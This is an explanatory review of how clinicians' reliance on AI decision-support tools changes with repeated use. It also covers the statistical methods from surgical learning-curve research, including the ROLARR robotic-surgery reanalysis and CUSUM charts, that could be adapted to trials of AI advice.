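# How clinicians' reliance on AI changes with use, and what that does to clinical trials

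## Why a clinician's hundredth case with an AI tool differs from the first

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as warning when two prescriptions interact. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) models, trained on past cases, to mark suspicious spots on a mammogram, draft an X-ray report or suggest a diagnosis. Most of these systems give advice and leave the decision to the clinician.

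Unlike a drug, which acts on the patient directly, an AI tool's recommendation affects the patient only by changing what the clinician decides. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) make this a formal assumption in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. A very accurate tool can therefore help nobody, either because clinicians ignore it or because it is right only where they were already right. When a trial finds no benefit, the reason may be how the tool delivers its advice rather than the quality of the advice.

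On her first case with an AI tool, a doctor does not know where it tends to fail. By the hundredth, she may have a good idea, or she may have stopped looking for failures. Researchers seldom check which has happened. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, about half of them in medicine. In every trial, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended. That count is approximate, because an AI search tool did the first pass and one author corrected it by hand.

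### Reliance and its failures

*Exposure* means how many cases a clinician has handled with the tool, or how long the clinician has used it. *Habituation* is any change in the clinician's response that repeated exposure causes. It includes improvement as well as the dulling that the word usually suggests.

*Reliance* is how far a clinician's decision follows the AI's output. It is best measured in cases where the clinician would have decided differently without the AI. For example, a family doctor relies on the software if he would have sent a patient home but refers him because the software rates his mole as suspicious. If the doctor would have referred the patient anyway, he only agrees with the software. An *override* is a final decision that contradicts the AI's output.

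Reliance also differs from the trust that clinicians report. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

*Calibrated reliance* means following the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The same pilot study cites Küper and colleagues, who found that 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, though their overall reliance was fairly low. Calibration is harder to achieve than trust. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explaining AI advice can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as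 well as right ones.

*Automation bias* is following an automated output without adequate checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these figures do not carry over to a working clinic, but wrong suggestions clearly made readers less accurate. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence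 use for psychologists* calls this an error of omission, and calls following bad advice an error of commission.

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts, including correct ones, as they accumulate. For example, a hospital doctor might read the week's first drug warnings carefully but close the fiftieth unread, even though it concerns a patient with failing kidneys.

*Deskilling* means that after a period of using a tool, a clinician performs worse without it than she would have if she had worked unaided all along. Suppose a trainee reads heart tracings with AI for a year. One day the system is down, and she misses a rhythm disorder that she would have caught had she spent the year reading alone. This is deskilling even if she reads better than she did a year ago. It is hard to measure because the comparison is with the reader she would otherwise have become.

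### What an agreement rate leaves out

Hospitals can easily log how often a clinician's final decision matches the AI's output, but a rising match rate does not necessarily mean that the clinician relies on the AI more. Suppose a radiologist's reports match the AI on 80 of 100 chest X-rays in her first month and on 90 of 100 in her sixth. Any of four changes could produce this rise. She may now be following the AI on ten films where it is right and she would have erred, which helps patients, or on ten where it is wrong and she would have been right, which harms them. She may have become a better radiologist who would have written the same reports unaided. Or the *case mix*, the make-up of the patients seen, may have shifted towards plainly normal films on which nobody disagrees. In the last two situations, the AI's advice has changed nothing.

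Wang and Baiocchi classify decisions by what the clinician would do with and without seeing the AI's recommendation. An "always aligned" decision matches the recommendation either way, and a "never aligned" decision matches it in neither case. A "yielding" decision matches only if the clinician sees the recommendation, and a "contrarian" decision matches only if she does not. The agreement rate among assisted cases counts both always aligned and yielding decisions, though only the yielding ones show reliance in the sense used here.

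To tell them apart, researchers also need to know what clinicians would have decided alone and what the right answer was. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the advice, so researchers compare groups of cases, hiding the AI's output in some but still recording it. A falling agreement rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the radiologist has stopped paying attention or that she has learned to catch the software's mistakes.

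### Learning curves

A *learning curve* plots a user's performance against experience. It has a starting level, a rate of change and a plateau where performance settles. A radiologist might get 70% of scans right when she first uses a new tool, then close half of the remaining gap to a plateau of 85% every 20 scans. She would reach 77.5% after 20 scans, about 81% after 40 and about 84.5% after 100, after which the curve is almost flat. A study of her first 20 scans would record an average of roughly 74%, and a study of scans 101 to 200 about 85%. If she gets 78% right without the tool, it would appear to lower her accuracy in the first study and raise it in the second.

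Real learning curves have fewer data points. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, 37 doctors used an AI system to help decide on diagnoses and treatment plans for cancer patients. Before they had the AI, none of them did this in under 30 minutes. With it, 16.2% did at the start of the study, 40% at three months and 67.7% at six months. The percentage was still rising when the study ended, so the results show a starting level and a rate of increase but no plateau.

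It also measures speed, which is a poor proxy for skill. Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2000), in *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies*, criticised surgical studies that tracked operating time for this reason. AI advice adds another problem, because doctors also get faster when they stop checking the output.

Ramsay and colleagues found 272 studies that formally assessed a learning curve. Over 90% concerned surgery or other treatment procedures and only 8% diagnosis, and nearly all were case series, or runs of patients with no comparison group. The idea of a learning curve therefore came to AI from a field where practice generally improves performance. A surgeon's hundredth keyhole operation is usually better than the first, but there is no comparable reason to expect this of a clinician's hundredth response to an AI recommendation, which may well be worse.

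### How much practice each stage of testing allows

Developers and hospitals usually test a medical AI in stages, although the field has no agreed names for the stages (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

Researchers first test a model retrospectively, by running it on stored records. Clinicians get no experience with the model at this stage unless researchers also ask some of them to judge old cases with its help, and even then they get little. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, each evaluator judged eight or nine patients. AI assistance changed about half of the decisions overall, but individual lung cancer evaluators changed anywhere from none to all of their decisions. With so few cases per person, the study could show little about how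 anyone's habits form.

The next stage is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the model processes live patients' data while staff cannot see its output. The hospital team in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began this way, partly because hidden output cannot cause automation bias. Staff also cannot learn from output they don't see, so their exposure is still zero. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 such studies and found that they overwhelmingly reported technical accuracy, with much less on how people and software would interact.

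An *early live evaluation* is a small study in which an AI tool's output first influences the care of real patients. Clinicians' exposure to the tool begins at this stage and often lasts days or weeks. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, a pilot of an AI clinical assistant, physicians rated the assistant over five days. Their satisfaction held steady, but this is weak evidence of how satisfied they would be in the fifth month.

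A *definitive trial* is a large comparative trial meant to settle whether the tool should be adopted. Size, though, comes mostly from adding people. Across the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median participant made 28 decisions, and trials with more participants tended to have fewer decisions from each. (Three-quarters of those trials took place in laboratories or used written cases, so 28 is only a rough guide to trials in working clinics, and the range ran from 2 to 4,680.)

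In routine use, clinicians quickly pass 28 AI-assisted cases. The 131 therapy practitioners surveyed in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* averaged 8.47 patient assessments a week, and over half of the practitioners had AI support for most of their assessments. At that pace, a practitioner who used the tool in at least half of her assessments would reach her 28th assisted case within seven weeks and would handle hundreds a year.

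The stages do not always happen in order, or at all. Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness, as reported by HealthDay (2026). For most tools, then, clinicians' longest exposure happens outside any trial.

### Buxton's law, and three ways out of scepticism

Evaluators have to decide when in this sequence to make the decisive comparison, a problem older than medical AI. In the early 1980s the British health department commissioned an evaluation of heart transplantation to help it decide whether to expand the existing programme, and the procedure kept changing while the evaluators studied it. *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom* (Drummond and Banta, 2009) recounts how this difficulty came to be called *Buxton's law*, after the principal investigator,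 Martin Buxton. The law holds that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, suddenly, it is too late.

Ramsay and colleagues explain that enthusiasts for a technique at first argue that it is too early for a rigorous trial because users have not yet mastered it. Later, the same people are convinced that the technique works, often on poor evidence, and object that a trial would unethically deny it to patients. Ramsay and colleagues proposed starting randomisation as soon as safety and basic training allow, and continuing well after performance settles. Researchers could then report the costs and benefits of introducing the technology separately from those of using it once performance is steady.

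Delaying a surgical trial until surgeons have more practice generally makes the new technique look better, but it is hard to predict how a similar delay would affect the results of a trial of AI advice. Vasey and colleagues point out that users adjust their trust as they gain experience, and that trialists need to understand this process to choose when to start collecting data. But they left trust out of their reporting checklist because researchers have no accepted way to measure it.

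A sceptical newcomer can go three ways: towards better judgement about when to follow the tool, towards deference, or towards neglect. Wang and Baiocchi write each as a simple model of the chance that a clinician's assisted decision matches the AI's recommendation:

chance of a match = q₀ + β_Z + β_S × S

Here q₀ is the chance of a match without the tool, β_Z is the immediate shift when the clinician first sees advice, S is a running score of past experience that starts at zero, and β_S is the weight given to that experience. For deference, β_S is positive and S rises with every assisted case. For better judgement, S also rises with every assisted case, but experience raises the chance of a match when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. For neglect, β_S is negative and S rises only after cases in which the AI was wrong.

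An invented example shows how the paths diverge. The decisions are yes-or-no, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The clinician would match the AI's answer on 60% of cases without seeing its advice, and on 70% when first shown it. β_S is 0.2 for judgement and deference, and −0.5 for neglect.

| | Matches the AI when it is right | Matches the AI when it is wrong | Matches overall | Correct decisions |
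|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assisted case | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Long use: better judgement | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Long use: deference | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Long use: neglect | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |

The clinician agrees with the AI most often if she comes to defer to it, but makes the most correct decisions if her judgement improves. When she defers, she is still right more often on average than in her first assisted case, because this AI is usually right and she was poor at spotting its errors to begin with. However, she now accepts nine in ten of the AI's mistakes, up from seven in ten. A clinician who was more accurate than the AI would make fewer correct decisions by deferring to it. With these numbers, a clinician who neglects the AI is as accurate as she would have been without it.

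These models are deliberately crude. The one for neglect assumes that clinicians learn whether the AI was wrong before their next case, which is plausible for a false alarm at the bedside but much less so for a cancer found two years after a scan. Real reactions can also be more abrupt. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes trust collapsing after clinicians saw an AI make errors, even when its performance stayed within the expected range.

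How soon these changes would show up in a trial depends on how quickly habits form. In the models for judgement and deference, the parameter ρ sets that pace, and after an unbroken run of assisted cases the score S at case *t* equals 1 − ρ^(*t*−1). With ρ at 0.98, a clinician has made 42% of the eventual shift by her 28th case and 86% by her hundredth.

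## A robotic surgery trial reanalysed for surgeons' experience

Surgical researchers face the same difficulty as evaluators of AI. When they compare two operations, they also compare how well practised the surgeons are at each. ROLARR, an international randomised trial in rectal cancer, is a useful example because its team planned to measure surgeons' experience and include it in the analysis.

The trial compared two kinds of keyhole surgery. In standard laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works with long instruments passed through small cuts. In robotic surgery, she controls robotic arms that hold the instruments. If either operation becomes too difficult, she has to open the abdomen, which surgeons call *conversion to open surgery*. ROLARR's main outcome was whether the robot made conversion less common, and the team regarded halving the odds as the smallest benefit that would matter.

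The team randomised 237 patients to robotic surgery and 234 to laparoscopic surgery. Every surgeon had to perform both, and the allocation balanced the two groups within each surgeon's patients, so differences in surgeons' general skill could not favour either method. But unequal familiarity with the methods could still affect the result, because laparoscopic surgery was well established, whereas many of the hospitals had acquired their first surgical robot at about the time they joined the trial. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, examined how much this imbalance affected the result.

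### Counting each surgeon's operations

The trial team first tried to keep learners out by requiring each surgeon to have done at least 30 keyhole operations for rectal cancer, including at least 10 laparoscopic and 10 robotic ones. This threshold was a compromise, because there was little evidence on how long robotic surgery takes to learn, and a stricter rule would have left fewer surgeons to recruit patients.

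Before their first trial patient, surgeons reported how many operations of each kind they had done. About every three months during the trial, they reported how many more they had done, including operations outside the trial. To estimate a surgeon's experience on the day of a particular operation, Corrigan and colleagues assumed that she had operated at a steady rate between reports.

In their example, a surgeon had done 98 laparoscopic and 56 robotic operations by 30 June 2014. Over the next 92 days she did three more laparoscopic operations and one more robotic one. A trial patient had surgery on day 86 of that period, when her estimated experience was:

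- laparoscopic: 98 + 3 × (86/92) = 100.8 operations
- robotic: 56 + 1 × (86/92) = 56.9 operations

The estimates of experience can include fractions of an operation, but this error is tiny compared with the differences between surgeons. Robotic experience at the time of surgery ranged from 10 operations to 183, and laparoscopic experience from 10 to 853. Half of the patients had a surgeon with fewer than 50 previous robotic operations.

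### From one odds ratio to a curve

Surgeons converted 28 of the 230 laparoscopic operations with a known outcome (12.2%) and 19 of the 236 robotic ones (8.1%). The odds of conversion were 28 to 202, or 0.139, in the laparoscopic group and 19 to 217, or 0.088, in the robotic group. Dividing the robotic odds by the laparoscopic odds gives an *odds ratio* of 0.63, where 1 would mean no difference.

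The trial's primary analysis, which adjusted for the surgeon and for patient characteristics such as sex and body mass index, gave an odds ratio of 0.614 (95% confidence interval 0.311 to 1.211). The data were compatible with anything from a two-thirds cut in the odds to a rise of about a fifth, so the trial did not establish that the robot helped.

A further analysis, also planned in advance, added experience. For a patient of surgeon *j*, the model is:

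log-odds of conversion = β₀ + u_j + β₁R + β₂f(E_rob) + β₃g(E_lap) + β₄R × f(E_rob) + β₅R × g(E_lap) + patient factors

R is 1 for a robotic operation and 0 for a laparoscopic one. E_rob and E_lap are the numbers of robotic and laparoscopic operations the surgeon has previously done, and f and g are curves fitted to the data. β₀ is a baseline common to all surgeons, and u_j raises or lowers it for surgeon *j*. Statisticians call u_j a *random intercept* because they treat the differences between surgeons as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The model is *multilevel* because it groups patients under surgeons.

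β₂ is the *main effect* of robotic experience. When R is 0, the terms containing R disappear, so β₂ describes how a surgeon's robotic experience relates to conversion in her laparoscopic operations. β₄ is the *interaction* between robotic experience and treatment. It describes how the gap between robotic and laparoscopic surgery changes as robotic experience grows. β₃ and β₅ do the same for laparoscopic experience.

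A surgeon probably learns more from her tenth robotic operation than from her hundredth, so a straight line may fit poorly. *Fractional polynomials* are a simple way to choose a curve, in which the analyst raises the number of operations to each of a few fixed powers and keeps whichever fits the data best. Corrigan and colleagues tried the powers −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and the natural logarithm, which by convention replaces power 0. The logarithm fitted best for robotic experience, so going from 20 operations to 40 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The cube fitted best for laparoscopic experience, but the choice hardly mattered because the estimated effect was negligible.

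With these curves in the model, the odds ratio for a surgeon of average experience (68 robotic and 152 laparoscopic operations) was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.168 to 0.953. The interaction β₄ was −1.076. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm, which is a 2.7-fold rise in robotic experience, therefore multiplied the odds ratio by e^−1.076, or 0.341. At 30 robotic operations the odds ratio was 0.968, so at 100 it was:

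0.968 × 0.341^ln(100/30) = 0.968 × 0.341^1.204 ≈ 0.265

Each doubling of robotic experience cut the odds ratio by slightly more than half. The last column below applies each odds ratio to the trial's laparoscopic conversion rate of 12.2%, as a rough guide to what that ratio would mean for patients.

| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio, robotic against laparoscopic | 95% confidence interval | Approximate robotic conversion rate |
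|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.968 | 0.432 to 2.172 | 11.8% |
| 50 | 0.559 | 0.265 to 1.180 | 7.2% |
| 68 (the mean) | 0.40 | 0.168 to 0.953 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.265 | 0.084 to 0.836 | 3.5% |

The odds ratios of 0.614 and 0.40 describe different surgeons, so the change between them does not show that a bias was removed. The 0.40 applies to a surgeon with the mean experience of 68 robotic operations, but a minority with very long experience raised that mean, and the median was about 50. At 50 operations the odds ratio is 0.559, which is close to the primary result, and its confidence interval, like the primary one, includes 1. The primary result was a reasonable average for the surgeons who took part, though the robot made almost no difference for some of them and apparently a large one for others.

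Laparoscopic experience had no clear effect on conversion in either group, which suggests that the surgeons had already finished learning that method. They were evidently still learning robotic surgery, so the entry rule had not excluded learners.

### How firm the result is

Only 47 operations in the trial ended in conversion, and the number of conversions limits what such a model can estimate more than the number of patients does. The confidence interval for the factor of 0.341 runs from 0.121 to 0.960. Expressed per doubling of robotic experience, the cut in the odds ratio could have been anywhere from 3% to 77%.

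A few patients also had a large influence on the result. Two surgeons with long robotic but short laparoscopic experience operated on 49 patients and converted only one. When Corrigan and colleagues left out that one patient, the factor fell from 0.341 to 0.249. This made the learning effect look stronger, so the finding does not depend on that patient. But the size of the effect is clearly uncertain, because leaving out one patient in 464 changed the factor by more than a quarter.

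Other checks were more reassuring. Corrigan and colleagues refitted the model without the patients whose surgeons were in the top quarter for either kind of experience, and the curve looked much the same. They also lacked experience data for the surgeons of two patients, so they tried 625 combinations of plausible values, none of which changed the estimates much.

The model also assumes that every surgeon has the same learning curve. Corrigan and colleagues tried to relax this assumption with *random slopes*, which let the effect of experience differ between surgeons, but the calculation did not converge. The model further assumes that skill never declines, even in a surgeon who has not used the robot for five years. Because a logarithm keeps rising, the fitted curve has no plateau and cannot show how many operations are enough.

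A deeper problem is that the trial did not randomise surgeons' experience. Patients were randomly assigned to robotic or laparoscopic surgery, so the comparison between the two operations is fair at any given level of experience. Randomisation does not protect comparisons between levels, because surgeons with 150 robotic operations may have had a particular talent for the robot, or worked in specialist hospitals with different patients. Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, accept that a curve of results against experience can help to choose an operation once the surgeon is known. But it cannot predict what would happen if the same patient went to a more experienced surgeon. ROLARR is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot did better with experienced surgeons, but weaker evidence that practice was the reason.

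### Giving each surgeon a separate curve

Despite these weaknesses, the ROLARR analysis was far more careful than most earlier work. In 60% of the 272 learning-curve studies that Ramsay and colleagues reviewed, researchers split a run of cases into parts, usually halves or thirds, and compared them. This can show that results changed, but not how fast or the level at which they settled.

For *Assessing the learning curve effect in health technologies* (2002), Ramsay, Wallace and colleagues searched other fields, including psychology and engineering, for better methods. They screened 9,431 abstracts and found 18 papers with techniques new to health technology assessment. All the methods designed for many operators with many cases each, including multilevel models, came from this wider search.

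Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies*, tried some of these methods on three sets of surgical data and found that no shape of curve fitted significantly better than the others. They recommended recording the operator's experience at every procedure and collecting data on cases outside the trial, much as ROLARR later did. They also warned that rare yes-or-no events are often the best measures of performance but the hardest to analyse, and ROLARR's 47 conversions are an example.

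*Statistical evaluation of learning curve effects in surgical trials* (Cook, Ramsay and Fayers, 2004) proposed *Bayesian hierarchical* (multilevel) *models* for adjusting a trial's result for learning. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. A hierarchical model can give each surgeon her own starting level, rate of learning and plateau, while assuming that all surgeons' values come from a common distribution. If a surgeon has few cases, her estimates depend heavily on what is known about the others.

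Suppose, for example, that surgeons convert 10% of operations on average, and that this average counts as much as 20 of a surgeon's own operations. A surgeon who converts 3 of her first 8 operations has a raw rate of 37.5%, but her estimated rate is (3 + 2)/(8 + 20), or about 18%. Once she has converted 30 of 80, her raw rate is the same, but the estimate rises to (30 + 2)/(80 + 20), or 32%, because there is now much more evidence about her. The same method can estimate the slope of a surgeon's learning curve.

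A Bayesian model might have produced an answer where ROLARR's random slopes failed, because a prior can rule out absurd values. But with so few conversions, the answer would have depended heavily on the prior. Priors could come from the surgeons themselves. Cook, Ramsay and colleagues (2012), in *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons' Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial*, surveyed participating surgeons about their experience and how they thought proficiency developed. Hierarchical models need a lot of data, and few trials have used them. Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, mentions one that did, a large trial of stitching materials and techniques for perineal repair.

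Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016), in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, added an estimate of how long learning lasts. Leaving out patient characteristics, their two-phase model is:

log-odds of death = g(x) while x < τ, and α once x ≥ τ

Here x is the operation's position in the surgeon's series, g is a falling curve, α is the plateau and τ is the point where learning ends. They fitted the model separately to three surgeons who had performed 727 operations to clear blocked lung arteries at the UK's national referral centre. The outcome was death in hospital.

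One surgeon appeared to finish learning after 21 operations and another after about 125. The third surgeon, who had taken up the operation first, stopped performing it for four years and seemed to lose some skill. Papachristofi and colleagues think he probably went through two periods of learning, but they had too little data to test a model with both.

The gap between 21 and 125 probably exaggerates how much the two surgeons differed in aptitude. The faster learner joined last, when the whole team knew the operation well. The slower learner, a senior colleague, supervised his training cases and chose easier patients for him. The senior surgeon had started on harder cases himself, and he took on more high-risk patients once the newcomer arrived. A change in case mix can look like a difference in learning, even when every operation is recorded.

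Papachristofi and colleagues suggest fitting these curves during the smaller studies that precede a definitive trial. Each surgeon would then start randomising patients only after their performance had levelled off at an acceptable standard.

### Keeping learning out of the trial

Trialists can also try to deal with learning through the trial's design. The simplest way is to require a minimum amount of experience, as ROLARR did. Cook describes a hernia trial that required surgeons to have done 10 keyhole repairs and then another five under supervision. A *run-in period*, in which surgeons practise the new operation before their results count, has a similar purpose.

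Some trials cannot set a high threshold because too few surgeons would meet it. This was the problem in a trial of cleft palate repair at 6 or 12 months of age. The trial team instead gave all the surgeons formal training, and the technique's inventor certified them as competent before they took part. The trial included 26 surgeons, who operated on 521 infants. Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues (2025) checked it for surgical learning in *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery*.

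Two of these surgeons had never used the technique before the trial, and they performed 154 of the operations. Their operating times fell by about an hour before levelling off at around 30 operations, while the experienced surgeons' times stayed roughly constant. The rate of fistula, an opening left in the repaired palate, did not clearly change with experience. Cumulative-sum charts, which plot a running tally of successes and failures, showed poor spells for both newcomers but no common trend. The learning curve in operating time therefore did not show up in the results for patients. Learning did little to distort the comparison between ages, because each surgeon operated on infants in both groups.

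*Expertise-based randomisation* instead assigns each patient at random to one of two groups of surgeons, each of which performs only the operation it knows well. Cook, Elders and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial*, found 43 such trials, including trials of psychotherapy as well as surgery. Across the trials that gave a figure, a median of 92% of patients received the treatment they had been allocated.

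The drawback is that the effect of the treatment becomes hard to separate from the effect of the people who deliver it. The median trial had six practitioners giving one treatment and five giving the other. If one small group happens to be more skilled, its treatment will look better than it is. Patients of the same surgeon also tend to have similar outcomes, which affects how many patients the trial needs, as *Clustering in surgical trials* explains. Only two of the 43 trials adjusted for this similarity, and only 12 stated the criteria for practitioners in both groups.

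Few surgical trials use any of these methods fully. Conroy, Rosala-Hallas and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized trials involving surgery did not routinely report considerations of learning*, examined 247 trials from 16 leading journals. Trialists specified surgeons' credentials in advance in 39% of the trials, used expertise-based randomisation in 2%, and analysed learning in only one trial.

Official guidance on learning effects is also limited. Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues (2022), in *Managing clustering effects and learning effects in the design and analysis*, reviewed 28 guidance documents for trialists. Eight discussed how to design a trial to allow for changes in delivery over time, four covered how to analyse learning, and none brought all the advice together.

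In their 2023 review, Corrigan and colleagues go further and argue that the standard advice addresses the wrong question. It offers trialists a choice between admitting only experts and admitting a representative mix of surgeons. An experts-only trial does not show how well the operation works when less experienced surgeons perform it, while a representative trial gives an average that goes out of date as surgeons gain experience.

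The ROLARR curve can illustrate the second problem. Suppose 80% of patients have a surgeon with 30 previous robotic operations and 20% have one with 100. At the approximate rates in the table, robotic surgery would lower the conversion rate from 12.2% to 10.2%. If the proportions were reversed, it would lower the rate from 12.2% to 5.2%. The average benefit would rise from 2 percentage points to 7 without any change in the robot or in how surgeons learn.

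Corrigan and colleagues therefore want trials to estimate the treatment effect at each level of experience. Trialists could recruit surgeons with a wide spread of experience and balance the two treatments within each level. No such designs were available at the time of their review.

### What has to change for AI advice

Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for surgery, because software can log every case in which a clinician sees its output. Researchers therefore don't have to interpolate between quarterly reports. Most other parts of the surgical model need to change for AI.

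Performance may fall with experience. A radiologist might spend months learning where an AI tool fails and then gradually stop checking it, so that her accuracy rises and later drops. The curves that Corrigan and colleagues considered could not show both phases, because each curve can only rise throughout or fall throughout.

Statisticians have faced a similar problem in stepped wedge trials, in which groups such as hospitals switch to a new treatment at different times. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) discusses an earlier model that let the treatment effect change with time since the switch, but only along certain types of curve. When the true curve was of another type, the model led to wrong conclusions. An analysis of AI advice should therefore allow for a curve that changes direction.

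Requiring minimum experience or a run-in period would still make the trial more like long-term use, but trialists could not assume that the trial showed the tool at its best, because practice might only have made doctors used to agreeing with it.

Right and wrong advice also need separate curves. Suppose researchers record the AI's output in every case but show it to the clinician in only some of them, chosen at random. They could then adapt the ROLARR model as follows:

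log-odds that the decision matches the AI = b₀ + u_j + b₁A + b₂C + b₃AC + (b₄ + b₅A + b₆C + b₇AC) × f(E)

A is 1 if the clinician sees the output, C is 1 if the output is correct, E is her exposure to the tool, and f increases with E. b₅ describes how the AI's influence on her decisions changes with exposure when the AI is wrong, and b₅ + b₇ describes the change when it is right. If her judgement improves, b₅ is negative and b₅ + b₇ is positive. Both are positive if she grows more deferential and negative if she increasingly ignores the tool.

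This model needs a reliable correct answer for each case and enough AI errors. In a trial with 464 patients, as in the ROLARR learning analysis, and AI output shown for half of them, an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would give clinicians only about 12 pieces of wrong advice. Even with 47 conversions, the ROLARR analysis could not estimate the learning curve precisely. Researchers can deliberately add errors to test cases, but not to the care of real patients.

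Updates to the tool cause further problems. Cook distinguishes each surgeon's learning from the refinement of the technology, and surgical trialists usually wait until an operation has stabilised before testing it. An AI developer, however, may release a new version halfway through a trial. A doctor's hundredth case with the tool could then be her tenth with the current version, and she might still be double-checking for faults that the developer has fixed. Analysts would have to count her cases separately for each version and estimate how much her old habits carry over. If every clinician received the update on the same day, its effect would be mixed up with the effects of anything else that changed then, so staggering the release would help.

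Surgical methodologists have proposed *tracker trials* for technologies that keep changing. These trials start randomising early and follow the technology through successive versions. Nobody had run a full one when Cook wrote in 2009, and Conroy and colleagues concluded in their 2022 review that running one would be very challenging.

Finally, practice with AI may alter the decisions clinicians make without it. In ROLARR, the equivalent question was whether robotic practice changed laparoscopic surgery. The estimate of β₂ was close to zero, at 0.074, but its interval ran from −0.706 to 0.854, so a 2.7-fold rise in robotic experience could have halved the odds of conversion in laparoscopic operations or more than doubled them. There is more reason to expect such an effect with AI, because clinicians do the same task with and without the tool. In the adapted model, b₄ and b₆ represent how clinicians'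 unaided decisions change.

If clinicians get worse at working without an AI tool, the tool can appear to improve. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly on her own and 82% with AI. A year later she still gets 82% right with AI but only 75% without it. The measured benefit has grown from 2 percentage points to 7, although the patients whose scans she reads with AI are no better off. Researchers could detect the decline by comparing her with colleagues who had never used the tool, as in an expertise-based trial, but those colleagues might differ from her in other ways. To be confident that the tool caused the decline, researchers would have to randomise how much each clinician uses it.

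## Cumulative-sum charts and the speed of reading AI-drafted X-ray reports

Surgeons who want to know when they have finished learning an operation often plot their operating times on a *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, and seldom fit multilevel models like the one in ROLARR. Bouché, Falkenrodt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery*, reviewed 216 studies, 46 of which used CUSUM. The chart's weaknesses matter for AI too, because researchers can time radiologists just as easily and may take falling times as proof that the radiologists have mastered a tool.

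To draw the chart, a surgeon first works out her mean operating time over the whole series. She then takes each case in order, subtracts the mean from its time and adds the difference to a running total. After case *i*, the total is:

S_i = (Y₁ − Ȳ) + (Y₂ − Ȳ) + … + (Y_i − Ȳ)

Y₁ is the time of the first case, Y₂ the time of the second, and so on, and Ȳ is the mean. The total rises while the surgeon is slower than her own average and falls once she is faster. It always ends at zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. A surgeon who speeds up therefore gets a hill-shaped chart, and researchers commonly treat the top of the hill as the end of learning. *The Learning Curve for Hand-Assisted Laparoscopic Total Gastrectomy in Gastric Cancer Patients*, for example, used the series' own mean of 317 minutes as the target and concluded that learning was complete after 50 cases.

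### A peak that moves when nothing has changed

Suppose a surgeon's first eight operations take 28, 26, 24, 22, 20, 20, 20 and 20 minutes. The mean is 22.5 minutes, and the running totals of the differences from it are 5.5, 9, 10.5, 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0, so the peak is at case 3. If she then does eight more operations of 20 minutes each, the mean drops to 21.25, the first five totals become 6.75, 11.5, 14.25, 15 and 13.75, and the peak moves to case 4. Her learning has not changed, but her 22-minute operation is now above the mean. Both peaks also put the end of her learning too early, because she first reached her steady time at case 5.

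When times fall steadily, the peak is the last case that took longer than average. If a surgeon gets faster by the same amount with every operation and never levels off, her chart will peak at case 25 if she plots 50 cases and at case 50 if she plots 100.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, found the same problem in the records of real surgeons. They used logs from da Vinci surgical robots to measure how long surgeons spent at the controls during hernia repair (1,486 surgeons), prostate removal (1,094) and hysterectomy for cancer (737). Every surgeon had done at least 100 operations of that type. Lin and colleagues grouped the surgeons by how quickly they had completed their first 20 cases and averaged the times at each case number within each group. They then drew one chart from the first 50 cases and another from the first 100. The table gives the case number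 at which each chart peaked.

| Time to complete first 20 cases | Hernia repair, 50 cases → 100 cases | Prostate removal, 50 cases → 100 cases | Hysterectomy, 50 cases → 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 14 → 37 | 17 → 49 | 19 → 47 |
| 26 weeks | 17 → 35 | 19 → 42 | 29 → 42 |
| 39 weeks | 20 → 39 | 24 → 35 | 21 → 39 |
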